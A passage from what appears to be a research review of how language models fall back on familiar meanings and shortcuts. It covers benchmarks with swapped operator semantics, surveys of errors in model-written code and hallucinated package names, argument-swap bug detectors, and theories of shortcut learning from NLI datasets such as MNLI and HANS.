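| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

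Thimmaiah and colleagues put the losses from changed symbol meanings and more complex programs at up to 40 to 60 points, but some were larger. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 92 points under KeywordSwap with the small-step rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3.

KeywordSwap lowered scores more than KeywordObf for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though KeywordObf changes more symbols. If the only difficulty were following new rules, KeywordObf should have been at least as hard. The difference suggests that the familiar symbols' usual meanings influenced the models' answers. Counting the wrong answers that match the program's output in ordinary C would provide stronger evidence, but the study reports only whether answers were correct.

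KeywordObf still caused substantial losses in the weaker models. This may be because models split the rare letters into several tokens, which makes the prompts longer and harder to read. The researchers tested this explanation on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each took up a single token, and its scores fell slightly instead of rising. At least for that model, the loss probably comes from difficulty applying unfamiliar rules.

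Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama-3.3-70B greatly under the standard rules and KeywordObf, but not under KeywordSwap. Writing out the steps helps a model keep track of a calculation, but it doesn't help if the model reads `+` as addition at every step.

QwQ-32B got 71% of the programs right when the prompt described the swap in K semantics and 7% when the prompt used small-step semantics. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, getting 63% right compared with 41% for K semantics. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 2 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Both models could evidently apply swapped meanings to many programs, but their success depended heavily on how the prompt presented the rules.

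### Longer programs

Gemini 2.5 Pro's success did not carry over to much longer programs. PLSemanticsBench includes 165 programs that a language model translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, and another 165 that a random program generator produced, with a median of 794 lines. The table gives the scores in the same format:

| Model and programs | Standard | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|
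| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated | 94 / 94 | 85 / 87 | 91 / 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated | 69 / 69 | 26 / 39 | 49 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini, translated | 96 / 95 | 76 / 65 | 86 / 90 |
| GPT-5-mini, generated | 51 / 55 | 14 / 17 | 23 / 23 |

The generated programs were hard even with the usual meanings, but the swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by another 30 to 43 points. The number of steps cannot be the main reason, because the translated and generated programs ran for about the same number, with medians of 180 and 190. The generated programs contain far more code, with deeply nested loops and conditions.

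The scoring also magnifies occasional errors, because one wrong variable makes the whole answer wrong. If a model applies the swapped meaning correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of completing 10 operations without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of completing 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results partly fit this pattern. On the generated programs with swapped meanings, it got 53% to 71% of the variables right in an average program, but all of them right in only 26% to 39% of programs.

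### Naming the rules and writing out the steps

In another task, models had to list, in order, the rules that apply to a single statement, without having to track changing variables. The swap lowered accuracy less on this task. QwQ-32B fell from 49% to 44% with the small-step rules, whereas its accuracy on final values had fallen from 98% to 7%. With the K rules, it scored 76% under KeywordObf and 85% under KeywordSwap.

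Thimmaiah and colleagues attribute the losses on this task to the models' expectations about symbols. That fits o3-mini, which lost 28 points under KeywordSwap and 9 under KeywordObf with the K rules. Several other models, including GPT-5-mini, lost about as much or more under KeywordObf than under KeywordSwap, so their expectations were probably not the main problem. The task may also be easier to complete without accepting the new meanings, because a model can find the rule for `+` by looking for that symbol in the prompt and give the rule's number without calculating anything.

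In the most demanding task, models had to produce a complete trace of a program, listing every rule in order and the value of every variable after each step. Only four of the 11 models ever produced a correct trace, even for the short human-written programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35%, with the small-step rules.

However, that score is weak evidence about priors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same score under KeywordSwap and KeywordObf, and a slightly lower one, 32%, under the standard rules. Its difficulty was evidently in producing a long, exact record, whatever the symbols meant. The swap did matter for o3-mini, which fell from 19% to 3% with the K rules.

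### Predicting whether a program fails

The long answers in PLSemanticsBench could hide a model's ability to follow the rules, so *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, September 2026) asked for much shorter ones. The study gave models a C* program and the rules, and asked whether the program would run successfully or stop with an error. For an error, the model also had to give the number of the rule that covers it.

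The researchers took 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and a variable that the program never declared. A model that always predicted success would score 17%. They tested nine open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results on the human-written programs, in percent and again with the K rules first:

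| Model | Standard | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99 / 98 | 77 / 71 | 98 / 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 / 99 | 79 / 78 | 91 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, step by step | 99 / 97 | 81 / 78 | 72 / 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90 / 87 | 75 / 78 | 32 / 45 |

The median loss across all the models was 19 points under KeywordSwap and 32 under KeywordObf, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. Taken alone, this would suggest that unfamiliar symbols are a bigger problem than familiar symbols with new meanings.

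The choice of errors offers a better explanation. Of the five faults, only division by zero involves a symbol that KeywordSwap changes. Under the new rules, `3045 / 0` is written as `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless to a reader who assumes that `*` multiplies. A model that ignored the swap would make most of its mistakes on the division-by-zero programs, but these are one-sixth of the total, so it could still score about 83%. KeywordObf replaces `break`, `continue` and `while` as well as the operators, so it can affect every kind of fault.

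The scores under KeywordSwap are close to what such a model would achieve. On the human-written programs, models that scored at least 90% under the standard rules dropped to between 69% and 81% after the swap. Marinov and colleagues also found that the models became worse at detecting division by zero, and suggest that the usual meaning of the division sign misled them. The smaller average loss under KeywordSwap therefore doesn't show that the models coped well with swapped meanings, because most questions could be answered without them.

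The scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Ministral 3 14B with step-by-step reasoning still dropped more under KeywordSwap than under KeywordObf. With the K rules, the DeepSeek model scored 98% under KeywordObf, where it had to learn new symbols from the prompt, and 77% under KeywordSwap, where it had to reinterpret familiar ones.

Some of the errors in this study were only clerical. In one five-line program, the DeepSeek model correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so the answer counted as wrong. Such mistakes lower the scores without showing that a model misunderstood the program.

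### A missing ability or a strong prior

Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that language models "lack a deep, abstract understanding" of code. Another possibility is that a model can follow new definitions but strongly tends to use the old ones. Such a model should fail mainly with swapped symbols, whereas a model that cannot follow supplied rules should also fail with unfamiliar ones. The test with `len` and `print` cannot separate these explanations because it has no counterpart to KeywordObf, which uses unfamiliar symbols.

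By this standard, Llama-3.3-70B fits the first explanation when it answers directly, since it scored 12% or less both with unfamiliar symbols and with swapped meanings. It fits the second better when it reasons step by step, since it scored about half with unfamiliar symbols and almost zero with swapped meanings. Many models seem to have both problems. With the K rules, for example, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 16 points when the symbols were unfamiliar and by 59 when their meanings were swapped.

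Training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will override the prior. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained this way, fell from 88% to 2% under KeywordSwap with the K rules. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini overrode the prior most of the time on short programs. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains on long programs.

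The successful models may also have avoided the conflict by using the rules to translate the program into ordinary C, then executing the translation with the usual meanings. A model that did this would still have to apply the new definitions correctly, but it would not have to override its prior at every step. Final answers don't show which method a model used. The measurements inside networks described later can show how a model tracks a variable's value.

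## Wrong order and wrong names in code that models write

Most of the code experiments so far asked models about finished programs. When models write programs themselves, they can put the right names in the wrong order or choose the wrong names. These errors take four main forms:

```python
# Swapped arguments, for a function defined as resize(height, width)
resize(width, height)

# Statements in the wrong order: this saves an empty list
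items.clear()
save(items)

# A wrong variable that is in scope: this should return net
net = price - discount
return price

# An invented function: nothing in the program defines it
return [find_path_to_glob(p) for p in paths]
```

The variable `price` is in scope, meaning the program can use it at that point, so Python raises no error. A model can also name a package that doesn't exist. A package is a published bundle of code that programmers install and reuse.

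Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. Calling an undefined function stops the program with an error. Swapping height and width produces a picture of the wrong shape, and a test that uses a square picture won't catch it. Surveys that rely on tests to find faults will therefore tend to undercount swaps.

### The parallel with swapped nouns

A model that reads "judge", "paid" and "actor" as an unordered set of words cannot tell who paid whom. Writing `resize(width, height)` when the function expects height first seems to be a similar mistake, because the names are right but their order is wrong. This similarity is the main reason to suspect that one kind of shortcut explains both mistakes.

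An NLI classifier can ignore order completely and still give a consistent answer, as BERT mostly did when it accepted sentences with subject and object exchanged. A model that writes code has to put one argument first. If it had learned only which names belong in the call, it would get the order wrong about half the time. To make the same mistake consistently, it needs a shortcut that favours one order, such as matching similar names or following the order that most libraries use.

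Another difference is that an NLI premise contains everything the model needs, while a function's definition is often somewhere else. Das, Aman and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations*, found that 89% of the calls in their sample of Python code used functions from other files, often in outside libraries. A model that guesses the argument order because it can't see the definition is not taking a shortcut in the sense used here.

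Training data should also discourage shortcuts more in code than in NLI, because every correct call to a function shows its argument order, whereas examples that contradict the overlap rule were rare in MNLI. Swapped arguments should therefore occur mainly with rare functions, or where a program uses a common function in an unusual way.

A model writes code from left to right, so one wrong choice can cause another. If it wrongly writes `width` as the first argument, it is likely to write `height` as the second. Invented names have no counterpart in NLI, because a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels.

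### Surveys of faulty code

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, examined 333 faulty Python functions from three early code models. The tasks came from real open-source projects, and each prompt gave the function's first line and a description. The researchers left out functions that depended on other code in the same project, because a model could not have known that code. These are some of their ten categories, in percent:

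| Type of fault | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the task | 22.8 | 24.1 | 15.0 |
| Missed a special case | 5.6 | 19.9 | 23.5 |
| Used an undefined function or object | 5.1 | 14.9 | 10.5 |
| Used a wrong or non-existent attribute | 7.6 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Relied too much on examples or words in the prompt | 8.1 | 3.5 | 7.2 |

The percentages are shares of all labels, and one function could have several. Judging by these figures, about 47 of the 333 functions, or one in seven, used something undefined. The survey includes only code that failed its tests, so it doesn't show how often models make such errors overall.

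The undefined function `find_path_to_glob` in the list above comes from this survey. The prompt asked Codex to turn the entries in `find_paths` into glob patterns, which are patterns such as `*.txt` that match file names. Codex's code only applied `find_path_to_glob` to each entry. Tambon and colleagues report that models usually build such undefined names from words in the prompt. They suggest that a model calls a non-existent function when it has difficulty with the task itself. In another example, the prompt asked for a parser's flags, and PanGu-Coder's code tried to read a non-existent `flags` attribute.

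This looks like reliance on shared words, since the invented name repeats the request without implementing it. But a programmer would also give a helper function a descriptive name, and then write the function. The prompt's wording explains why Codex chose this name, but not why it never defined the function.

None of the ten categories covers swapped arguments or statements in the wrong order. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare. If swaps made up 1% of faults, a sample of 333 would contain only about three, and those might have been counted as misinterpretation.

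Other surveys classify naming errors more finely. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (2024) includes a type called "Misremembered Name", in which a model defines a function and then calls it by the wrong name. Ignorance of a library can't explain this error, because the model has just written the correct name. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) covers errors in using an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. It separates invented methods and parameters from real ones that don't suit the task.

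*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied stronger models, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on 2,268 short Python and Java problems. Returning the wrong variable accounted for only 0.47% of the mistakes, apparently about three cases. API misuse, which includes both choosing the wrong function and giving the right one the wrong arguments, accounted for 10.8%. Swapped arguments would probably belong in this category, but the study did not count them separately. Short exercises also give models few chances to swap arguments, because most solutions need few calls to unfamiliar functions.

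### Repeating human slips

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested whether models repeat programmers' mistakes. They collected 16,899 Java bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement, for example by replacing one identifier with another. They gave each model the code before the faulty statement, then checked whether its continuation matched the bug or the fix.

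The larger Codex model reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. It wrote something else in the other 10,180 cases, and about 90% of the 401 that were checked manually were wrong. Most of the other models also reproduced about twice as many bugs as fixes. The largest CodeGen model had the best ratio, at 1.3 bugs per fix.

The test used only places where a person had already made a mistake, so it does not show that two-thirds of what these models write is faulty. The code leading up to a mistake may make the wrong statement look natural. Codex gave similar probabilities to the bugs and the fixes it reproduced, so a programmer could not have used its confidence to spot the bugs.

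The prompt may also have contained too little information. If two variables would both make sense, the preceding lines may not show which one the programmer needs. When Jesse and colleagues added a comment that another model had generated from the fixed code, the number of fixes from the larger Codex model rose to 5,149, almost as many as the 5,329 bugs. Fixes increased most for bugs involving a wrong identifier or a wrong method.

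However, a comment based on the fixed code can reveal the answer, so the researchers also tried comments generated from the faulty code. With these, the same Codex model still produced 71% more fixes than without a comment, but also 36% more bugs. The CodeGen and PolyCoder models produced fewer fixes and a worse ratio of bugs to fixes, as expected if the comments misled them.

The dataset lists swapped arguments as a separate type, but only four of its 16,899 bugs are of that type. Jesse and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from so few. The count is also weak evidence of how common swaps are, since the dataset contains only bugs that somebody found and fixed, and only those that met the researchers' selection rules.

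### Invented packages

Researchers have measured invented package names on a much larger scale, because they can check a name against a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. These errors are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models often invent, then wait for someone to install it.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the study's overall figure as 19.7%.

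Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, with one answer per prompt and 199,840 answers in total. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
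| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

The best commercial model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the newer models did no better. But DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model among them, was now about as accurate as the commercial ones. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, which would make their rates look too low. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts, so its rate is less comparable.

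Small models still invent far more packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models had an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python. One with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an invented package. The same study would have reported 32.3% if it had treated modules that come with Python as missing packages. When Churilov corrected an earlier version of the study, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The largest correction was for valid import statements that the earlier version had counted as invented packages. For example, Python programs import the package `opencv-python` under the name `cv2`. Someone who searches the registry for every imported name will therefore mistake some correct code for an error.

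The same mismatch may explain why models invent packages. Tutorials often refer to a package by the name used in the import statement, and Churilov suggests that models learn to use that name for installation too. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. Programs written with Ember, a JavaScript framework, import modules such as `@ember/service`, which looks like a separate package but exists only inside Ember's main one. Models sometimes try to install it separately.

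The rule "install the name that the program imports" is simple and often works, so following it resembles a shortcut, but Churilov did not test whether models follow it. The prompt doesn't contain the registry, so a model that has never learned the correct name can do little better than guess from conventions.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of them differ from a real package name by a single character. This suggests that models confuse similar names, but PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so many made-up names would be close to a real one by chance. Churilov doesn't compare the invented names with random plausible ones.

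The security risk has been modest so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those hosted malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### What bug detectors reveal about names

Names also help find swapped arguments. Pradel and Sen trained a neural network to do this in *DeepBugs* (2018). They took calls from existing JavaScript code, assumed that most were correct, and swapped the first two arguments to produce wrong examples. The network learned to distinguish the original calls from the swapped ones by the names of the function, the arguments and, where available, the parameters (the names a function's definition gives its inputs).

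With this detector and similar ones for other errors, Pradel and Sen reached 89% to 95% accuracy on artificial bugs in 150,000 files. They also found 102 real mistakes, and 68% of the warnings they checked were correct. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) compares the individual words within names and uses statistics about typical calls when the names don't help.

Das and colleagues measured how well names alone reveal the order. For each argument and its parameter, they calculated:

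similarity = (argument words also in the parameter + parameter words also in the argument) / (all words in both names)

The argument `img_width` and the parameter `width` share one word, so their similarity is (1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The similarity of `img_height` and `width` is 0. The check accepts a call if the average for its two arguments exceeds 0.5.

The check accepted 69% of the correct calls and only 5.5% of the swapped ones. Matching names are therefore a good cue to argument order in ordinary code, which satisfies the first of the three conditions for a shortcut. This result doesn't show whether models that write code depend on the cue. The cue can also fail, as it did for the 31% of correct calls that the check rejected. For example, when the arguments are called `w` and `h`, the similarity is 0 in either order.

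Das and colleagues then built BugProbe, a detector that doesn't need the function's definition. It examines the code around a call and the earlier lines that use each argument. They trained and tested it on about 1.7 million calls from popular Python projects, each in its original form and with the first two arguments swapped. BugProbe classified 91.1% correctly, compared with 81.8% for a Python version of DeepBugs. On 55 real swaps and their corrected versions, BugProbe was 80.9% accurate, while DeepBugs was 53.6% accurate, close to chance.

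BugProbe tends to raise false alarms about correct calls with pairs such as `width` and `height` or `x` and `y`, because these names occur in such similar surroundings that a swap hardly changes the context. It also tends to miss swaps when the names are generic, such as `a`, `b` or `data`, because these names carry little information.

Models that write code may have trouble with the same pairs, but these results don't show that they do. BugProbe is a small network that averages its numerical representations of the words in each piece of context, which discards their order. Large language models keep much more information about position. The code also came from public repositories rather than a sample of model-written programs.

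The accuracy on artificial bugs also exaggerates BugProbe's practical value, because half of the examples contained bugs. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls contain a swap. At the rates in the study, BugProbe would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,040 false alarms. Programmers can avoid swaps by naming each argument, as in `resize(height=h, width=w)`, so that the order doesn't matter. In the projects that Das and colleagues collected, 9.1% of all calls named every argument.

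### Predictions of the shortcut explanation

If models place arguments by matching names, they should swap arguments more often when an argument's name resembles the wrong parameter. Suppose a program rotates an image by 90 degrees and then calls `resize(height, width)`. The old width is now the height, so the correct call is `resize(old_width, old_height)`. A model that matches names would write `resize(old_height, old_width)`. If a model swapped the arguments much more often with these names than with neutral names such as `a` and `b`, the names would be the likely cause.

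A model might instead rely on what it has learned about the usual argument order, as in the earlier example of a library whose copying function reverses the usual order of source and destination. If so, it should make many mistakes with that library, even when the prompt includes the function's definition, and few with an otherwise identical library that uses the usual order.

A similar rule could put statements in the wrong order. Given the instruction "Save the list, but remove duplicates first", a model that follows the order of the text would save the list before removing the duplicates. Rewording the instruction as "Remove duplicates from the list, then save it" should prevent the error.

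A literature search found no study that directly tests the first prediction in model-written code or reports how often models swap arguments, though such studies may exist. It is also unclear whether anyone has tested models on libraries with an unusual argument order.

Some indirect evidence supports the first prediction, but it concerns function names. One problem that Chen and colleagues used asks for a function that removes every element occurring more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2] becomes [1, 3]. The function was named `remove_duplicates`, and GPT-4's code removed only the extra copies, which would give [1, 2, 3]. After the researchers renamed the function `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, GPT-4 wrote correct code.

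The original error matched what the name suggested, as expected if the model used a shortcut. But the new name also restates the task, so it may have helped by repeating the instruction. Testing a neutral name such as `func0` would have distinguished these explanations. The Face/Off experiments did include neutral names, and models completed functions much worse with misleading names than with neutral ones. Both results show that names can influence what a model writes, but neither involves the order of arguments.

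The closest evidence for the second prediction is confusion between programming languages. Chen and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved in one language but not the other. In one of them, a model used `split` in Python as if it worked as in Java. Java's `split` can divide a text at any character that matches a pattern, so one call can split it at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, while Python's `split` divides it only at the exact text it receives. The error fits a prior that carried over from Java, though the model may just not have learned how the Python version works.

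The third prediction also has only indirect support. In the school mathematics problems described earlier, a model subtracted lost banknotes at the end because the text mentioned them last. In a related result on code, Chen and colleagues found that the position of an instruction affected whether a model followed it. When a prompt listed the vowels and then added that "y" counts only at the end of a word, the model applied the rule about "y" incorrectly. It wrote correct code after the researchers moved that rule before the list. They did not test whether the model wrote its code statements in the order of the text.

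### Other explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of swapped arguments:

| Explanation | When swaps should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Matching names | An argument's name resembles the wrong parameter | Neutral names |
| Following the usual order | A library reverses that order | A library with the usual order |
| Missing knowledge | The library is rare and its definition is absent | Showing the definition |
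| Lost context | The definition is far from the call | Repeating it just before the call |
| Ambiguous instructions | The request allows more than one order | Clearer wording |

Missing knowledge is the best-supported explanation so far. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) compared prompts with and without the function's signature, the line that gives its name and parameters. Without the signature, models often got the number or order of the arguments wrong, and their functions failed when the tests called them. This is the most direct evidence about argument order in these studies, but it concerns functions that the models defined themselves. The prompt did not specify the order the tests would use, so a wrong guess was not a shortcut.

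The study also counted these failures mainly through type errors, which Python raises when, for example, a function receives text where it needs a number. Swapping two numbers usually wouldn't raise one. A model could therefore swap arguments of the same type even when the signature is present, and the failure would appear only as a wrong result.

Missing knowledge also explains many invented packages. In the study of eight models, adding retrieved information to the prompt lowered the average rate of invented packages in Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. The remaining errors may have occurred because the retrieved information was incomplete or because the models did not always use it. A follow-up could check whether these errors occur mainly where the correct package has an unexpected name.

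There is less evidence that lost context causes these errors. "Misremembered Name" errors fit this explanation because the model has already written the correct name, but they would fit a shortcut better if the wrong name were consistently the more common one. The error involving the rule about "y" also fits lost context, since moving the rule fixed the error without adding information.

Chen and colleagues attributed 56% of the coding mistakes they studied to ambiguous or misleading wording in the task, 21% to poor examples, 5.7% to incorrect knowledge from training, 4.4% to misleading function names, and 4.1% to the position of information. To check a cause, they changed the relevant part of the prompt and tested whether the model then wrote correct code.

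These shares are rough, because almost any change to a prompt can alter the answer, and the researchers do not report how often an irrelevant change would also have fixed the code. The shares also cover all kinds of mistakes on short exercises, which seldom require an unfamiliar library, so swapped arguments in larger projects could have quite different causes.

Some of the ambiguous cases may also involve learned priors. One task asked whether two words "have the same characters", meaning the same set of letters regardless of how often each occurs. A model compared the count of each letter instead, as if checking for anagrams. Checking for anagrams may be the more familiar task, but it is also a reasonable reading of the sentence, so the error doesn't show that the model ignored information it should have used.

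## Why training produces shortcuts: theory and retraining experiments

The four models that did badly on HANS had all learned inference from MNLI, where few examples show that shared words can mislead. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that support and contradict each heuristic:

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Heuristic is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
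| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

The 261 exceptions to the overlap rule are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second rule that such pairs are contradictions and keep the overlap rule for everything else. The overlap rule would then be right in 94% of the remaining pairs, with 128 exceptions, or about one in every 3,000 training examples. One of these exceptions pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

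McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would have the same gap, since MNLI already covers several genres.

### What the training loss rewards

For each training example, the loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model can detect full overlap but not sentence structure. If the overlap rule is right in a share *p* of these pairs, the model does best by giving "entailment" the probability *p*. Treating the other two labels as one, its average loss on these pairs is

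L(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This loss is 0.34 for *p* = 0.892, and 0.22 for *p* = 0.944, after the negation rule handles its 133 pairs. But fully overlapping pairs make up only 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 examples, so the remaining loss averages about 0.0013 per example over the whole dataset. Guessing among the three labels would give a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. Learning how structure affects these pairs would therefore reduce the loss by only about a thousandth of the guessing loss, and raise training accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. A large network could get the same benefit by memorising the 128 exceptions.

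The calculation also shows that the strict overlap rule applies too rarely to account for much of BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI. BERT probably learned a graded version, in which it is more likely to predict entailment when more words are shared, and HANS tests the extreme case. The counts above don't cover partial overlap, so they cannot confirm this.

### Words that reveal the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that human bias makes such cues almost unavoidable in realistic datasets. They define a "competency problem" as an ideal language task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every feature *i*. For example, "amazing" would be as common in bad film reviews as in good ones, since a competent reader knows it can be negated or sarcastic.

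They then model a biased annotator, who draws examples from this ideal task. When an example has feature *i* and the label 0, the annotator rejects it with probability rᵢ and draws again. In the resulting dataset,

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

For instance, suppose 100 reviews contain "amazing" and half of them are negative. An annotator who rejects half of the negative ones keeps 50 positive and 25 negative reviews. Two thirds of the remaining reviews are positive, so the word now predicts a positive label. Gardner and colleagues say the results resemble the biases in existing datasets, but they don't claim that people work this way.

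Collecting more data with the same bias does not help. They measure how far an observed share p̂ departs from the unbiased share p₀ with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where *n* is the number of times the feature occurs. A rejection rate of 10% raises the share from 50% to 52.6%. That gives a *z* of 0.5 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, but 5.3 after 10,000. The theory therefore predicts that larger datasets will contain more statistically reliable cues, including weak ones.

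Gardner and colleagues tested this on SNLI, an NLI dataset older than MNLI, and found that a very large number of its 28,000 distinct words were associated with a label. Some associations were obvious, such as "nobody" with contradiction. Others were weak but involved frequent words, such as "for" and "to" with the neutral label.

Fine-tuned models were tested on one-word inputs to see whether they used these associations. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. For a model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference was only 2 points. This fits the theory, but the two models also had different architectures, and one-word inputs may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

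The analysis concerns single words, but full overlap can also count as a feature. MNLI's counts give it a *z* of about 58, while the threshold for the words in SNLI is about 5. However, annotator bias explains only part of this correlation, since overlap can also affect the correct answer.

### Features that are easy to extract

When several features predict the label, which one a model uses depends on more than correlation. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that it depends on how easily the model's representations reveal the feature after pre-training and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

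They measure the first, called extractability, with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations. The measure is based on the probe's minimum description length (MDL), which is roughly the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the inputs and a probe that learns as the labels arrive. The faster the probe learns, the fewer bits are needed. *MultiContrievers* (2024) calculates extractability by dividing the number of bits needed without a probe by the number needed with one. For example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits without a probe, so if a probe reduces this to 200, the extractability is 5.

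*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) explains that comparing a surface feature *s* with the target feature *t* that settles the answer requires two probes. The probe for *t* separates examples that have both features from examples that have only *s*. The probe for *s* separates examples that have only *s* from examples that have neither, so each probe can use only the feature it tests. If the ratio of their minimum description lengths, MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*), is below 1, the surface feature is easier to extract, and the model should need more counterexamples before it relies on *t*.

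This could explain why BERT accepted swapped subjects and objects despite doing well at subject-verb agreement. Word overlap may be easier to extract, and MNLI contains few examples where relying on it gives the wrong label.

Lovering and colleagues report that extractability, or how easily a model can extract a feature, predicts when fine-tuned language models rely on spurious heuristics. The 2023 study found a similar preference for easily extracted features in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. On four toxicity tasks with GPT-2, the extractability ratio between the surface and target features ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, and in two of the tasks the surface feature was harder to extract. A model is less likely to rely on a surface feature when it is harder to extract than the target.

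### A preference for simple boundaries

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) look for the cause of shortcuts in the training procedure. They count a feature as simpler when the best boundary for separating two classes with it has fewer straight pieces.

One of their artificial datasets has 50 features, any one of which is enough to classify every example correctly. The first feature separates the classes with a single cut, because its value is positive for one class and negative for the other. Each of the other 49 needs four cuts, because the classes alternate across five bands of its values.

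Shah and colleagues trained networks on this data, then replaced a feature's values with those from randomly chosen examples, so that the feature no longer revealed the class. The networks' performance fell to chance when the simple feature was randomized but did not change when all 49 complex features were. Networks trained on pictures of a handwritten digit above a car or truck likewise relied only on the digit.

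Networks still relied on the simple feature even when noise limited its accuracy to 95%, and they ignored features that would have given 100%. This resembles MNLI, where the overlap rule is right in 89% of the pairs it covers. If overlap is a simple feature and grammar a complex one, the theory predicts that a model will ignore grammar entirely.

That prediction is too strong for BERT, which rejected some of the misleading overlap items. Pre-training may have made grammar easier for BERT to use than the complex features in the artificial data. It is also unclear how many straight pieces a boundary based on "all the words are shared" would need. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because its features are easier to define. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with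 one hidden layer, which are far simpler than BERT.

The three theories are compatible but imply different remedies. If the cause is a correlation in the data, counterexamples should help. If a cue is too easy to extract, the number of counterexamples needed depends on what the model learned in pre-training. If training itself favours simple features, changing the data may not be enough.

### Adding the missing examples

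McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from the HANS templates and added them to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8%. The overlap rule gives the wrong answer on half of the added pairs, so its accuracy on fully overlapping pairs in the training set fell from 89% to 53%. BERT retrained on this data scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

BERT might simply have learned the thirty templates, so the researchers ran five more experiments, each leaving six templates out of the added data and testing the model on those six. The table compares BERT's accuracy before the additions with its accuracy on the withheld templates afterwards:

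| Withheld construction | Correct answer "non-entailment" (%) | Correct answer "entailment" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs, such as "probably" and "certainly" | 8 → 84 | 100 → 96 |
| Relative clauses (overlap items) | 18 → 84 | 99 → 100 |
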